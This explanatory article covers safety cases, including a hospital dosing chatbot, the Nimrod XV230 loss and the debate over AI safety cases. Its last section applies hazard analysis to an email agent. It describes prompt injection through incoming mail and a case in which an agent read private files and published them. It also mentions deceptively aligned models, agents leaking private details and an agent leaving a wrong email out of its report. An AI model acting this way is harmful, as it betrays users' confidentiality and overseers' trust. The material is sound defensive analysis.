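# How AI safety cases and evaluations match safeguards to a system's specific failure modes

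## Failure modes, safety cases and checklists

People who build or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) can try to make a system safe in two broad ways. They can apply the same requirements to every system of a class, such as a minimum test score or human approval of each output. Or they can find out how a particular system fails, choose safeguards for those failures and show that the safeguards work. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and defence have used the second approach for decades. They present the result in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) reported growing interest in the method among academics, governments and the companies that build the most capable AI models.

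### A chatbot that confuses units

Suppose a hospital gives the nurses on its children's wards a chatbot that answers questions about doses from the hospital's drug handbook. A nurse types in the drug and the child's weight, and the chatbot returns a dose. Most answers are right, but when the handbook gives a dose in micrograms per kilogram, the chatbot sometimes returns the right number with the wrong unit. For example, it says 5 milligrams instead of 5 micrograms, which is a thousand times too much. The drug comes in 5-milligram vials, so the nurse draws up one whole vial and sees nothing odd about the dose.

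A failure mode is a particular way in which a system can go wrong, described closely enough to test for. One example is a chatbot that swaps micrograms for milligrams in weight-based doses. Anyone can test for this by writing fifty dosing questions and counting the swaps, whereas "the chatbot is sometimes inaccurate" is too vague to act on. *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the UK Ministry of Defence's standard for defence contractors, defines a failure mode as an unintended behaviour that could be hazardous once the product is part of a larger system. The larger system matters because the same swap might hurt nobody on a ward where the infusion pump refuses any dose above a limit.

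A hazard is a potential source of harm. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new staff at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives water on a staircase as an example. On the ward, the hazard is a wrong dose on the screen of a nurse about to act on it. Risk is the probability that the harm occurs, combined with its severity. If the nurses ask 20,000 weight-based questions a year and the chatbot swaps the unit in one answer in 500, it gives 40 wrong answers a year. If nurses notice three in four, ten children a year receive a thousandfold overdose, and some may die.

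A safeguard is any measure that makes a failure less likely or less harmful, from retraining the model to restricting who may use it. The risk that remains with safeguards in place is called the residual risk, and someone must decide whether to accept it. At the Ministry of Defence, only an "accountable person" with the power to make executive decisions about safety may do so. The contractor who built the equipment estimates the risk but cannot accept it on the ministry's behalf. In the hospital, someone like the medical director would decide, and the company that sold the chatbot would have no say.

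### What a checklist would ask for

A generic requirement is a rule or test that applies to every system in a class, regardless of its failure modes. Two common ones for a medical chatbot would be an accuracy test and a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each answer before anyone acts on it.

Suppose an accuracy test has 1,000 medical questions and a pass mark of 95%. If five of the questions concern micrograms per kilogram and the chatbot gets all five wrong, it loses only half a percentage point and still passes comfortably. The nurse is already the human in the loop, but she sees a plausible number that matches the vial in her hand and has no second source to check it against. The test would expose a chatbot that knew little medicine, and the nurse would probably stop an answer about the wrong drug, but both safeguards are unlikely to catch this failure.

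To choose a safeguard for the swap itself, the hospital could borrow the order of preference that the Ministry of Defence imposes on its contractors:

1. Eliminate the hazard. The chatbot never states an amount and only opens the right page of the handbook.
2. Substitute something safer. An ordinary calculator program does the sum.
3. Add an engineering control. A separate program reads the drug, the amount and the unit in each answer, looks up the highest permitted dose for the child's weight, and withholds any answer above it.
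4. Add an administrative control, such as a rule that a second nurse checks the handbook.
5. Issue protective clothing and equipment, which has no use here.
6. Monitor, so that a pharmacist who reads the logs can correct errors after the fact.

The human in the loop is an administrative control, fourth of six. Suppose the hospital chooses the third option, the dose check. It suits the failure because a swapped unit produces a visible sign, an amount far above the limit. Under the defence standard, contractors are to look for observable signs like this that could trigger a safeguard.

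The check also catches only a narrow range of errors. If the chatbot makes the opposite swap and writes micrograms for milligrams, the child gets a thousandth of the dose and the check lets it through. If the chatbot confuses two drugs with similar names, the amount may be well within the wrong drug's limits. A function can also cause harm when it works as designed, which is why contractors must examine normal functions as well as faults. For example, a chatbot that rounds to the nearest milligram is harmless on an adult ward but dangerous among newborns. The value of a tailored safeguard therefore depends heavily on how well someone has searched for failures, and engineers have formal methods of hazard analysis for that search.

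### The safety case

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces safety cases to a series of disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. According to Buhl and colleagues, companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had until then mostly demonstrated that a plant was safe by showing that it followed specific design rules. The accidents led critics to doubt that following these rules made anyone examine the safety of the whole plant.

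The Ministry of Defence now defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument must be convincing, sound and clear, and must show that the system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The ministry's guidance for its project teams, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), distinguishes the safety case from the safety case report. The case contains all the argument and evidence, and grows from the first concept until the system leaves service. The report summarises the case at one point in that period.

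Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objectives state what must be true for the system to be safe enough, the arguments explain why the objectives hold, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which the case is valid. They fill in these parts for an imaginary general-purpose model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is that the model has a yearly probability below one in ten million of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The evidence includes test results, a report by outside red-teamers (people whose job is to make the system fail) and a forecast of how far later improvements could raise the model's abilities. The scope includes an expiry clause. The case allows for a year of better prompts and tools and a certain amount of further training, after which the developer must write a new case. Buhl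 and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

The argument is usually the hard part to write. Its author starts from one large claim that nobody could test directly and splits it into smaller claims which together imply it, then splits those, until each one rests on something a person can inspect. The chatbot's case might begin like this:

- The chatbot is safe enough for nurses to use on the children's wards, with the present model and the present handbook.
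  - A. A wrong-unit overdose from the chatbot reaches a child less than once in 20 years.
    - A1. The wards ask at most 20,000 weight-based questions a year. *Evidence: usage logs.*
    - A2. The chatbot swaps the unit in at most one answer in 500. *Evidence: 12 swaps in 10,000 past questions from the wards.*
    - A3. The dose check misses at most one swap in 1,000. *Evidence: 3,000 swapped answers, all of them stopped.*
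    - A4. No answer reaches a nurse without passing through the check. *Evidence: a review of the software and a month of logs.*
  - B. Every other dosing failure that the hospital knows of is at least as rare. *Evidence: a branch like A for each failure.*
  - C. The hospital has searched well enough for failures it did not know of. *Evidence: a pharmacists' review and incident reports from other hospitals.*

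Claim A follows because 20,000 × 1/500 × 1/1,000 gives 0.04 overdoses a year, or one in 25 years. The support for A3 depends heavily on the size of its test. If the check missed one swap in 1,000, it would catch all 3,000 swaps in a test only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), so a clean run of 3,000 is fair evidence that the true rate is no worse. A clean run of 300 would support only a rate of one miss in 100, which would mean an overdose every two and a half years. All of this assumes that the swaps in the test resemble the ones the chatbot makes on the ward.

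The calculation leaves out the nurse's own vigilance. A nurse who notices three errors in four would extend the 25 years to a century if the nurse and the program missed errors independently. But the errors the program misses may well be the ones that look most like ordinary doses, so the nurse may miss them too.

Claim C is the weak one because tests on known failures, however many, provide no evidence about it. A reviewer can also easily miss what a tidy argument leaves out. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) take this objection from earlier critics of the method, one of whom had investigated the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft. Clymer and colleagues recommend that an outside team write a "risk case" against the system for the decision-maker to read alongside the developer's safety case. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety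 cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

Engineers often draw the argument as a chart. In goal structuring notation, which Clymer and colleagues use, a rectangle contains a claim, called a goal, and a parallelogram contains the strategy for splitting it, such as "argue over each known failure". An author can attach a probability to each box and combine the probabilities into an overall estimate, much as the sum under claim A does.

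A safety case can include a checklist. The ASEMS guidance calls for evidence that the project has complied with all applicable law and standards. It also calls for evidence that the safety requirements are valid and come from a thorough analysis of the system, which a completed checklist cannot provide. Buhl and colleagues distinguish safety cases from checklists by their top-level claim. A safety case has to defend a claim about an outcome, rather than about a product ("the design meets the standard") or a process ("we ran the best available tests"). Its readers presume that the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

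### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer could make about an advanced AI system into four kinds.

- Inability: the system lacks the capability to cause the harm in any realistic setting, as a chatbot that can only open handbook pages cannot get a unit wrong.
- Control: the system might cause the harm if left to itself, but the measures around it prevent that, which is the hospital's argument about the dose check.
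- Trustworthiness: the system could cause the harm and will not, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the system to be safe.

They expect developers to rely on the four in roughly that order as systems grow more capable. For an inability argument, a red team lists the ways in which users or the system itself could cause the harm, then designs simpler proxy tasks that the system would have to be able to do in order to carry out any of them. The developers train the model specifically to do those tasks, and it must still fail. The red team is the weak point of the argument, because users may find a method it never thought of, such as wrapping the model in software that makes up for its weaknesses. The developers therefore have to argue that their testers came close enough to what determined outsiders could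 do.

### How safe is safe enough

The 20-year figure in claim A is arbitrary. British safety law has a general rule for setting such limits, which is that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under the test the Court of Appeal set out in 1949, whoever is responsible for the risk must weigh it against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. They may decline a measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

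Under ALARP, a measure can be compulsory even if it costs more than it is worth, whereas an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. In HSE's two extreme examples, £1 million is plainly too much to spend to spare five workers bruised knees, but plainly required to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. There is no formula for the cases in between. If the hospital could add the calculator program for £30,000, the presumption is that it must, even with the dose check already in place. It could probably refuse to post a pharmacist on every ward day and night.

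HSE's inspectors settle most cases by asking whether the company follows recognised good practice. A new technology may have none, so inspectors then weigh the risk directly against the sacrifice needed to reduce it. ALARP does not mean zero risk, and HSE says plainly that harm will sometimes occur even where a company has done everything the law requires. The Ministry of Defence requires contractors to reduce an intolerable risk whatever the cost. Below that level, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major industrial hazards, people tolerate a residual risk on the understanding that someone reviews it periodically, because knowledge of the danger changes and better controls appear.

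ALARP belongs to a goal-setting style of regulation, in which the law sets what a company must achieve and lets the company choose how, whereas prescriptive regulation specifies the means. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, by Penny, Eaton and colleagues, illustrates the difference with a cliff. A goal-setting rule requires that people be kept from falling off it, and a prescriptive one requires a one-metre-high rail along the edge. Pure versions of either are rare, according to *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation*, a paper on the UK government's website. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act sets goals, but HSE notes that the law also sets specific requirements for some of the more dangerous work.

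Prescriptive rules have advantages. An inspector can measure a required rail in a minute, and any passer-by can see whether it is there. Buhl and colleagues grant that fixed rules are easier for outsiders to scrutinise, more consistently enforced and often cheaper to comply with, while a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, and its approval depends on a reviewer's judgement. They still think safety cases suit the most advanced AI better, because experts cannot yet name the precise steps that would make such a system safe, developers know far more about it than any regulator does, and there are few enough developers for regulators to review each case properly. The last two reasons also favour the developers, who write the case and hold most of the information a reviewer would need to challenge it.

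Whichever style of regulation applies, four questions test whether a safeguard fits the failure it is meant for, and they work as well for an aircraft or a driverless car as for a language model:

1. How did people find the failure: by analysis beforehand, by testing, or because someone got hurt?
2. Why did they choose this safeguard over the alternatives?
3. What showed that it worked, and did that evidence come from anyone other than its designers?
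4. What did they miss?

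## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case that missed the hazard

On 2 September 2006 a fire broke out aboard Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft on a mission over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. The aircraft exploded six minutes after the first warning, and all 14 people on board died. The year before, the Ministry of Defence and its contractors had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. It listed the hazard that destroyed XV230 as entry H73.

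The Defence Secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and he published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its executive summary, republished online as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he blames a dangerous design, a safety case that failed to deal with it, and a decade of cuts and reorganisation at the ministry.

### Fuel beside a hot pipe

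A duct in the Nimrod carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut down engines in flight and restart them. According to a Society of Petroleum Engineers brief on the accident, the duct ran close to fuel pipes and through the bottom of a bay beside one of the fuel tanks. The duct's pipes reached about 400 degrees, so any fuel that gathered in the bay could catch fire.

The danger grew over two decades. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added an air-conditioning pack, fed by the same hot air, in about 1979, and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling or, less probably, leaked from a coupling between pipes. He had no doubt that the duct ignited it. How the fuel reached the duct is less certain because enemy forces cut short the search of the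 crash site and most of the wreckage later disappeared.

Haddon-Cave described the flight in a 2013 speech to the oil industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. The first warnings came within 90 seconds of the end of refuelling. The crew followed their drills and turned for Kandahar airfield, but they had no chance of controlling the fire, which was in a part of the lower fuselage that nobody could reach in flight and that had no automatic extinguishers.

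### Hazard H73

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and a project team at the ministry carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open", so work on them was unfinished, and 30% "Unclassified", with no risk rating. The two groups overlap, since H73, the fire hazard from the duct, was in both. Many of these hazards carried only a vague recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave found that at the handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately kept from its customer how many hazards were still open or unclassified.

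The ministry's team then rated the outstanding hazards itself and marked H73 "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader later told the inquest that they had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable". He said it should have had a higher grade, which would have warranted further action.

A hazard that could kill everyone on board can still be rated tolerable if assessors judge it unlikely enough. The Nimrod's history gave little reason for that judgement. The fleet had suffered fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, and in November 2004 part of the hot-air ducting on another Nimrod, XV227, ruptured. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have served as a warning.

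The weakest claim in the hospital's safety case was that the search for unknown failures had been thorough enough. The Nimrod's engineers, by contrast, had found the hazard and numbered it, but nobody properly worked out how likely it was or what would stop it, so a longer list of hazards would not have helped.

### Paper safety

Most of the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a document to complete. According to Haddon-Cave, the ministry gave the project to a fairly junior person with too little supervision, and its team failed to read BAE Systems' reports carefully. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

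In a later speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave added that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, had helped to write the safety case, and that very few people there knew it existed. He called the result "paper safety", meaning documents that declare equipment safe while the danger remains. He had seen similar faults across the armed forces. Consultants wrote at great length to justify their invoices, gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and described decades-old aircraft as they were originally designed, not as they were now. Auditors checked compliance with the process but not the quality of the argument.

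The Nimrod safety case never addressed the lack of a fire-suppression system in the bay. A team following the ministry's current order of preference would have first asked whether the aircraft could do without the duct or air-to-air refuelling, then considered extinguishers as an engineering control. The hazard was instead rated "Tolerable", which ended the search for a safeguard before anyone considered these options.

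Haddon-Cave believed a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. It would very likely have exposed the hazard, since the fuel and the hot duct were open to inspection. It is harder to know whether the ministry would then have paid for a repair or grounded the fleet. Its logistics organisation was trying to cut costs by 20% in five years, and senior staff had begun to put financial targets ahead of airworthiness. Haddon-Cave also thought XV230 would probably have been scrapped by 2006 if its replacement had arrived on time.

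### The recommendation to write "risk cases"

The review made 84 recommendations, and the government accepted almost all of them. The ministry set up a Military Aviation Authority to oversee airworthiness. For safety cases, Haddon-Cave recommended that:

- the armed forces or their regulator should write them, instead of paying industry to do so;
- the people who fly and maintain the equipment should have a major role;
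- each type of equipment should have one short case that lasts for its whole life, backed by a single register of risks;
- the name should change to "risk case", to remind authors that their job is to manage risk and that they should not assume safety.

John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, had given him similar advice. They said that the argument should be "the risks are controlled", since no system is absolutely safe, and that it should point out where more work is needed. They also thought it counterproductive to reconstruct the safety case that an old aircraft's designers ought to have written.

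The Ministry of Defence kept the name "safety case", and its guidance still describes the method as best practice. Haddon-Cave was still defending it in 2017, when he called safety cases "invaluable" if used properly but warned that they can become a comfort blanket.

### Do AI safety cases repeat the error?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, warn that safety cases for the most capable AI models could become paper safety too. The three work at York, where much of the research on safety cases is done. They point out that proponents of AI safety cases justify them by citing the method's use in aviation and nuclear power. That history supports using safety cases for AI only if AI developers also adopt the engineering practices behind them, and the three researchers think developers mostly have not.

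Their main complaint is that published AI safety cases mostly begin with a finished model. The developer tests it for dangerous abilities or behaviour, finds nothing serious enough to prevent its release, and bases the safety argument on those results. Clymer and colleagues, for example, say that they focus on deployment decisions. By contrast, an aircraft engine is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm. They also test what happens when a bird strikes the engine, but this is one step among many.

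An AI developer that followed this practice would start its record before training. It would note why it filtered certain material out of the training data, or why it rejected a design that performed better but made the model's reasoning harder to read. It would keep adding to the record through release and use, until it retired the model.

Feakins and colleagues at York also criticise how AI researchers construct safety arguments. In one published template, evidence is attached directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no explanation of why that evidence is enough. Clymer and colleagues restrict their framework to catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal, which engineers would normally treat as a hazard, then counts as one only if it causes that much damage, and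 who would decide.

The comparison with aircraft engines is limited because engineers can often calculate how much a stronger part will reduce the chance of a break, while AI developers can rarely predict what a change in training will do. They have to train the model and test it. The York researchers accept that formal mathematical methods will probably struggle with systems this complex, so even a record that began before training would rely heavily on tests.

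It would still be useful, because some safeguards are easy to add only at the start. A developer can filter the data before training a model, but filtering it afterwards would mean training the model again. The Nimrod's safety case came some 30 years after the duct was fitted, long past the point when the duct would have been easiest to move.

### Eliminate, reduce, accept

Feakins and colleagues recommend the usual sequence in safety engineering. Developers eliminate a hazard if they can. Otherwise they reduce its risk by changing how they build or operate the system, or by limiting the consequences. The risk's owner then accepts the remaining risk or pays for more work. Throughout, the developer keeps a hazard log, a running list of hazards and what people have done about each.

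They illustrate the sequence with a model that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons:

1. The model has this ability because its training data include relevant science. The data are too large for the developer to remove all of it, so it cannot completely eliminate the hazard.
2. The developer reduces the risk with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model on people's judgements of its answers. Some harmful requests still succeed.
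3. It reduces the risk further with deliberative alignment, which teaches the model written safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering.
4. The risk owner may accept that RLHF has made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

The last step is odd because sycophancy is a side effect of the second step, and the example never estimates how much weapons risk remains after the third. A risk owner who signed off at this point would accept a risk of unknown size, much as the ministry did with H73.

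The paper also contains a longer example, a chart in goal structuring notation. Feakins and colleagues split the argument by hazardous event and then by stage of the model's life. In outline, with some of the evidence left out, it runs:

- The AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in the setting where people use it.
  - The risk of hazardous CBRN output is sufficiently controlled.
    - During development. *Evidence: filtering the training data cut harmful outputs by X%.*
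    - At deployment. *Evidence: red-teamers needed more than X hours to get past the safeguards, and only verified users have full access.*
    - After deployment. *Evidence: monitoring catches harmful behaviour at a rate of X%.*
  - The risk of deceptive alignment is sufficiently controlled. (A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training while pursuing some other aim.)
    - During development. *Evidence: a change in training made the model's stated reasoning X% more faithful to its real reasoning.*
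    - After deployment. *Evidence: automated checks on a sample of prompts detect unfaithful reasoning with X% accuracy, compared with human reviewers.*

The structure makes it easy to see whether a developer relied on a single stage. For example, a developer that tested only its finished model would have nothing to put under "during development".

But every X is blank, and the example gives no rule for how large each must be. The hospital's claims could be multiplied together to give an accident rate, whereas an X% improvement in faithful reasoning has no obvious connection to the probability of a catastrophe. The chart has a marker for confidence that the list of hazardous events is complete, but leaves that open too. The York paper presents the chart as a basic case study to build on, so the gaps are not surprising, but they show that a through-life structure leaves the hardest measurements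 undone.

The top line is also the kind of claim that worried Haddon-Cave. He warned in 2017 that a chart that starts from the claim that the system is safe can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the people writing it look for support. He had seen charts several yards long and thought their complexity gave false comfort. The lower boxes in the York example, where the claim is only that a risk is controlled, are closer to what McDermid and Kelly had recommended.

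### Greenblatt's objections and the replies

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that AI companies should write safety cases. He expects the task to distort researchers' judgement, because someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe will tend to find reasons to think so. He would rather they published risk reports, which set out the evidence about what could go wrong. He also worries about tests that count in a model's favour if it passes but wouldn't change anyone's plans if it failed.

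The Nimrod illustrates both problems. Its engineers started out believing the aircraft was safe, and it kept flying with hazards they had left open. Feakins and colleagues agree with much of this, but reply that Greenblatt is describing a bad safety case and that a good one collects evidence about risk throughout development. That is how a safety case ought to work, but the ministry's rules in 2002 already called for one that identified, assessed and mitigated catastrophic hazards, and the Nimrod team still produced one that made the aircraft safe only on paper.

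Joshua Clymer, the lead author of *Safety Cases*, gives a more practical defence. He thinks safety cases are valuable mostly because they help the people who write them think more clearly. Working on them led him to a problem he would otherwise have neglected: a model may misbehave too rarely for tests to reveal it but often enough to do harm once it is widely used. As a safeguard, he proposes using a varied set of AI models that are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time. This is one researcher's account of his own experience, but it shows that writing a safety case can sometimes uncover a failure mode.

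The objection that safety cases take too much work is harder to answer. In the nuclear industry, they can run to hundreds of pages and take regulators a long time to review. Clymer believes that AI companies could write comprehensive safety cases now, but that publishing them would take more work than it is worth. He too prefers risk reports for the near term. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases, acknowledge the criticism that they can give a false sense of assurance, because sound safety cases are very hard to write and hard to review.

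Greenblatt also expects safety cases to have little effect on how companies behave, especially the less responsible ones. If very capable AI arrives within about four years, he doubts that any company could show with high confidence that it is safe. That would require far better security against theft of the model, and good protection against a model that secretly works against its developers. He also thinks a company that failed to show this would be unlikely to slow down on its own. If these forecasts are right, voluntary safety cases would mainly restrain companies that were already careful. Requiring safety cases by law would meet part of the objection, provided that the regulator had the staff to review them and the power to reject them.

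The two sides are closer than they appear. Greenblatt's risk report resembles the risk case that Haddon-Cave wanted, since both begin with what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues had instead proposed that an outside team write a risk case to accompany the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. This is a fair point about the history, but not a reason to reject a second document by someone with no stake in the answer. Nobody wrote one for the Nimrod, although the ministry was paying QinetiQ for independent advice.

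### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Evidence from other industries that safety cases work is weak. Sujan (2016), a review of several industries, cites studies that found a lack of evidence that they work as a tool for regulators. Eight years later, Buhl and colleagues still had little evidence to cite. Sujan's review also notes the criticism that bad safety cases contributed to accidents by encouraging a tick-box approach.

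Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in goal structuring notation. Such wide use shows that engineers found the notation convenient enough to adopt, but not that those aircraft crashed less often.

Inquiries after accidents provide more detail, and they show that the Nimrod's faults are common. Haddon-Cave recounts that Lord Cullen heard similar complaints in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A senior railway inspector told Cullen that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Another witness said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. But inquiries examine only the cases that failed, so they cannot show how many accidents other safety cases prevented.

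Better evidence is hard to get because major accidents are rare. Suppose an industry has a disaster once every ten years on average, and safety cases would halve that rate. The chance of ten years with no disaster would be 37% without safety cases (e⁻¹) and 61% with them (e⁻⁰·⁵), so ten quiet years would be weak evidence that safety cases had helped. Industries also tend to adopt safety cases after a disaster, along with new equipment, new regulators and more attention from managers, any of which might explain an improvement.

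## Prompt injection in an email agent: from hazard analysis to design

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a mailbox or a calendar, that it can use without a person carrying out each step. The model chooses a tool, reads the result as text, and then chooses again. Anyone who can write text that the model reads may therefore influence what it does next. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an incoming email, and the agent follows them as if its user had written them.

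*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case on the code-hosting site GitHub in which injected instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish their contents. Reading files and publishing code are ordinary work for such an agent, but the harm came from doing one after the other.

On the Nimrod, an engineer could have found the hazard by looking for fuel near a hot pipe. An email agent may have no faulty part, so the analysis has to cover how its parts interact.

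### A method for accidents in which nothing breaks

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method designed for this kind of problem. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives several examples of losses in which every component met its specification. One is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the legs touched the ground. The leg sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but the software requirements omitted it, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

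STPA treats safety as a problem of control. A controller is any person, team, or program that gives commands, and accidents happen when those commands are unsafe or fail to take effect. The four steps of the analysis are to define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, list the unsafe commands, and explain what could cause them.

### Losses and hazards

Suppose a small accountancy firm gives its office manager an agent that can search her mailbox and send email in her name. She asks it to chase unpaid invoices and answer clients who want appointments.

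The analyst first identifies who has a stake in the system and what they value, then defines a loss for each thing they value. Clients value confidentiality, so one loss is a stranger obtaining their tax records. The office manager values her reputation, so another is people acting on a false message sent in her name. Clients also want answers, so a third is a client paying a penalty because nobody replied to a question about a tax deadline.

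In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions, and the designers must have some control over it. The arrival of a malicious email does not count, because the firm cannot stop strangers from writing to it. The firm's analyst might list three hazards:

- The agent's outgoing mail contains information that the recipient has no right to see.
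- An email that the office manager did not want goes out in her name.
- A client's urgent question goes unanswered.

Reversing a hazard gives a constraint on the whole system. For the first hazard, the constraint is that outgoing mail must contain only information its recipient has a right to see. This constraint isn't limited to attacks, so it also covers accidental leaks.

### The control structure

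The next step is a diagram of who commands whom, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. For the email agent it has three levels of control:

- The firm's IT administrator decides which tools and folders the agent may use, and sees the system's logs.
- The office manager gives the agent tasks and approves its drafts. She sees the drafts and the agent's reports.
- The agent tells the mail system to search or send. It receives the text of messages and notices of delivery.

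A client or stranger who writes to the firm is outside the system and has no authority over the agent, so their email should reach it only as feedback. In a prompt injection, the agent treats this feedback as a command, which gives the sender the office manager's authority. This can happen because, as Doshi and colleagues explain, agent software often adds a tool's output to the same running text as the user's request, where it can influence all the model's later reasoning.

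The diagram also shows a weakness unrelated to attackers. The office manager learns what the agent did mainly from the agent's own reports, so if it sends the wrong email and leaves that email out of its report, she may never find out. She needs a list of sent messages that comes directly from the mail system.

### Four kinds of unsafe command

For every command in the diagram, the analyst asks whether it could be unsafe in each of four ways:

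1. Nobody gives the command when it is needed. The agent does not reply when a client asks about tomorrow's tax deadline.
2. Someone gives the command when it is harmful. The agent emails a client's tax records when the recipient is a stranger.
3. The command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order. The agent sends a price quotation before the office manager has approved it.
4. The command stops too soon or lasts too long. The administrator leaves the agent's access to the whole mailbox open after the task that needed it has ended.

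The fourth type applies only to commands that last for some time. Sending an email is over at once, so the example uses mailbox access instead.

Each entry has to state the circumstances that make the command unsafe, since emailing tax records to the client who owns them is part of the agent's job. Leveson and Thomas say that the four types are provably complete, meaning that every unsafe command fits at least one of them. The analyst still has to think of the circumstances. For example, an analyst could follow the method and still overlook that a client's former bookkeeper might be on an old email thread.

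### Causes and constraints

The last step asks why each unsafe command might occur. A controller may follow bad rules, or have a false picture of the situation because its feedback is wrong, missing, late or misread. A sound command may also fail to take effect. To include security, the analyst asks at each point whether an adversary could bring the problem about. Each cause then calls for its own constraint:

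| Unsafe command | Possible cause | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| No reply about the tax deadline | A spam filter withholds the client's message | The mail system must show the office manager what it withholds |
| No reply about the tax deadline | The mail server rejects the reply, but the agent records it as sent | The agent must wait for confirmation before it records a reply as sent |
| Tax records go to a stranger | The agent treats text in an incoming email as an instruction | Text in incoming mail must not choose the agent's actions or recipients |
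| Tax records go to a stranger | The agent copies private details into a routine email, with no attacker involved | The mail system must block information that the recipient has no right to see |
| Tax records go to a stranger | The office manager approves the email without reading it | Requests for approval must be few, and must show the recipient and the attachments |
| A quotation goes out too early | The agent mistakes text in an email for the office manager's approval | Approval must go directly from the office manager to the mail system |
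| Mailbox access lasts too long | Nobody can see which permissions are still active | Access must expire when the task ends |

The leak of tax records appears three times because it has three causes, and a safeguard for one may do nothing about the others. For example, a filter that looks for hidden instructions cannot prevent a leak when there are none. Doshi and colleagues describe such a leak. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease to a calendar, where it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the user's coworkers.

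This step relies heavily on the analyst's imagination. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal way to write down the causes, partly because newcomers can get stuck here and partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

### FMEA and its priority number

Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA), a more traditional method, starts with the parts of a system or the steps of a process. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* describes how a team from several disciplines draws a flowchart, identifies possible failures and their causes and effects, and calculates a priority number for each failure.

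The team ranks each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. According to the trade magazine Quality Digest, 10 means severe, very likely or impossible to detect. The team multiplies the three ranks to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, then addresses the failures with the highest numbers first.

The email agent could send a client's tax records to a stranger, which the team rates 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection. It could also put an old phone number in the office manager's signature, which the team rates 3, 6 and 5. Multiplying the ratings gives 90 for both failures, so the method treats a serious breach of confidentiality and a minor nuisance as equally urgent.

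The ranks are ordinal, so they put failures in order without measuring the distance between them. A failure ranked 9 for severity is worse than one ranked 3, but it may be three times as bad or ten thousand times as bad. Suppose a leak costs the firm £500,000 and happens once in 100,000 emails, while a wrong phone number costs £50 and happens once in 1,000. The expected cost per email is £5 for the leak and 5p for the phone number, a hundredfold difference, yet the two failures have equal scores. If the phone number went wrong once in 200 emails and the team raised its occurrence rank to 7, it would score 105, higher than the leak, although its expected cost would be only 25p per email.

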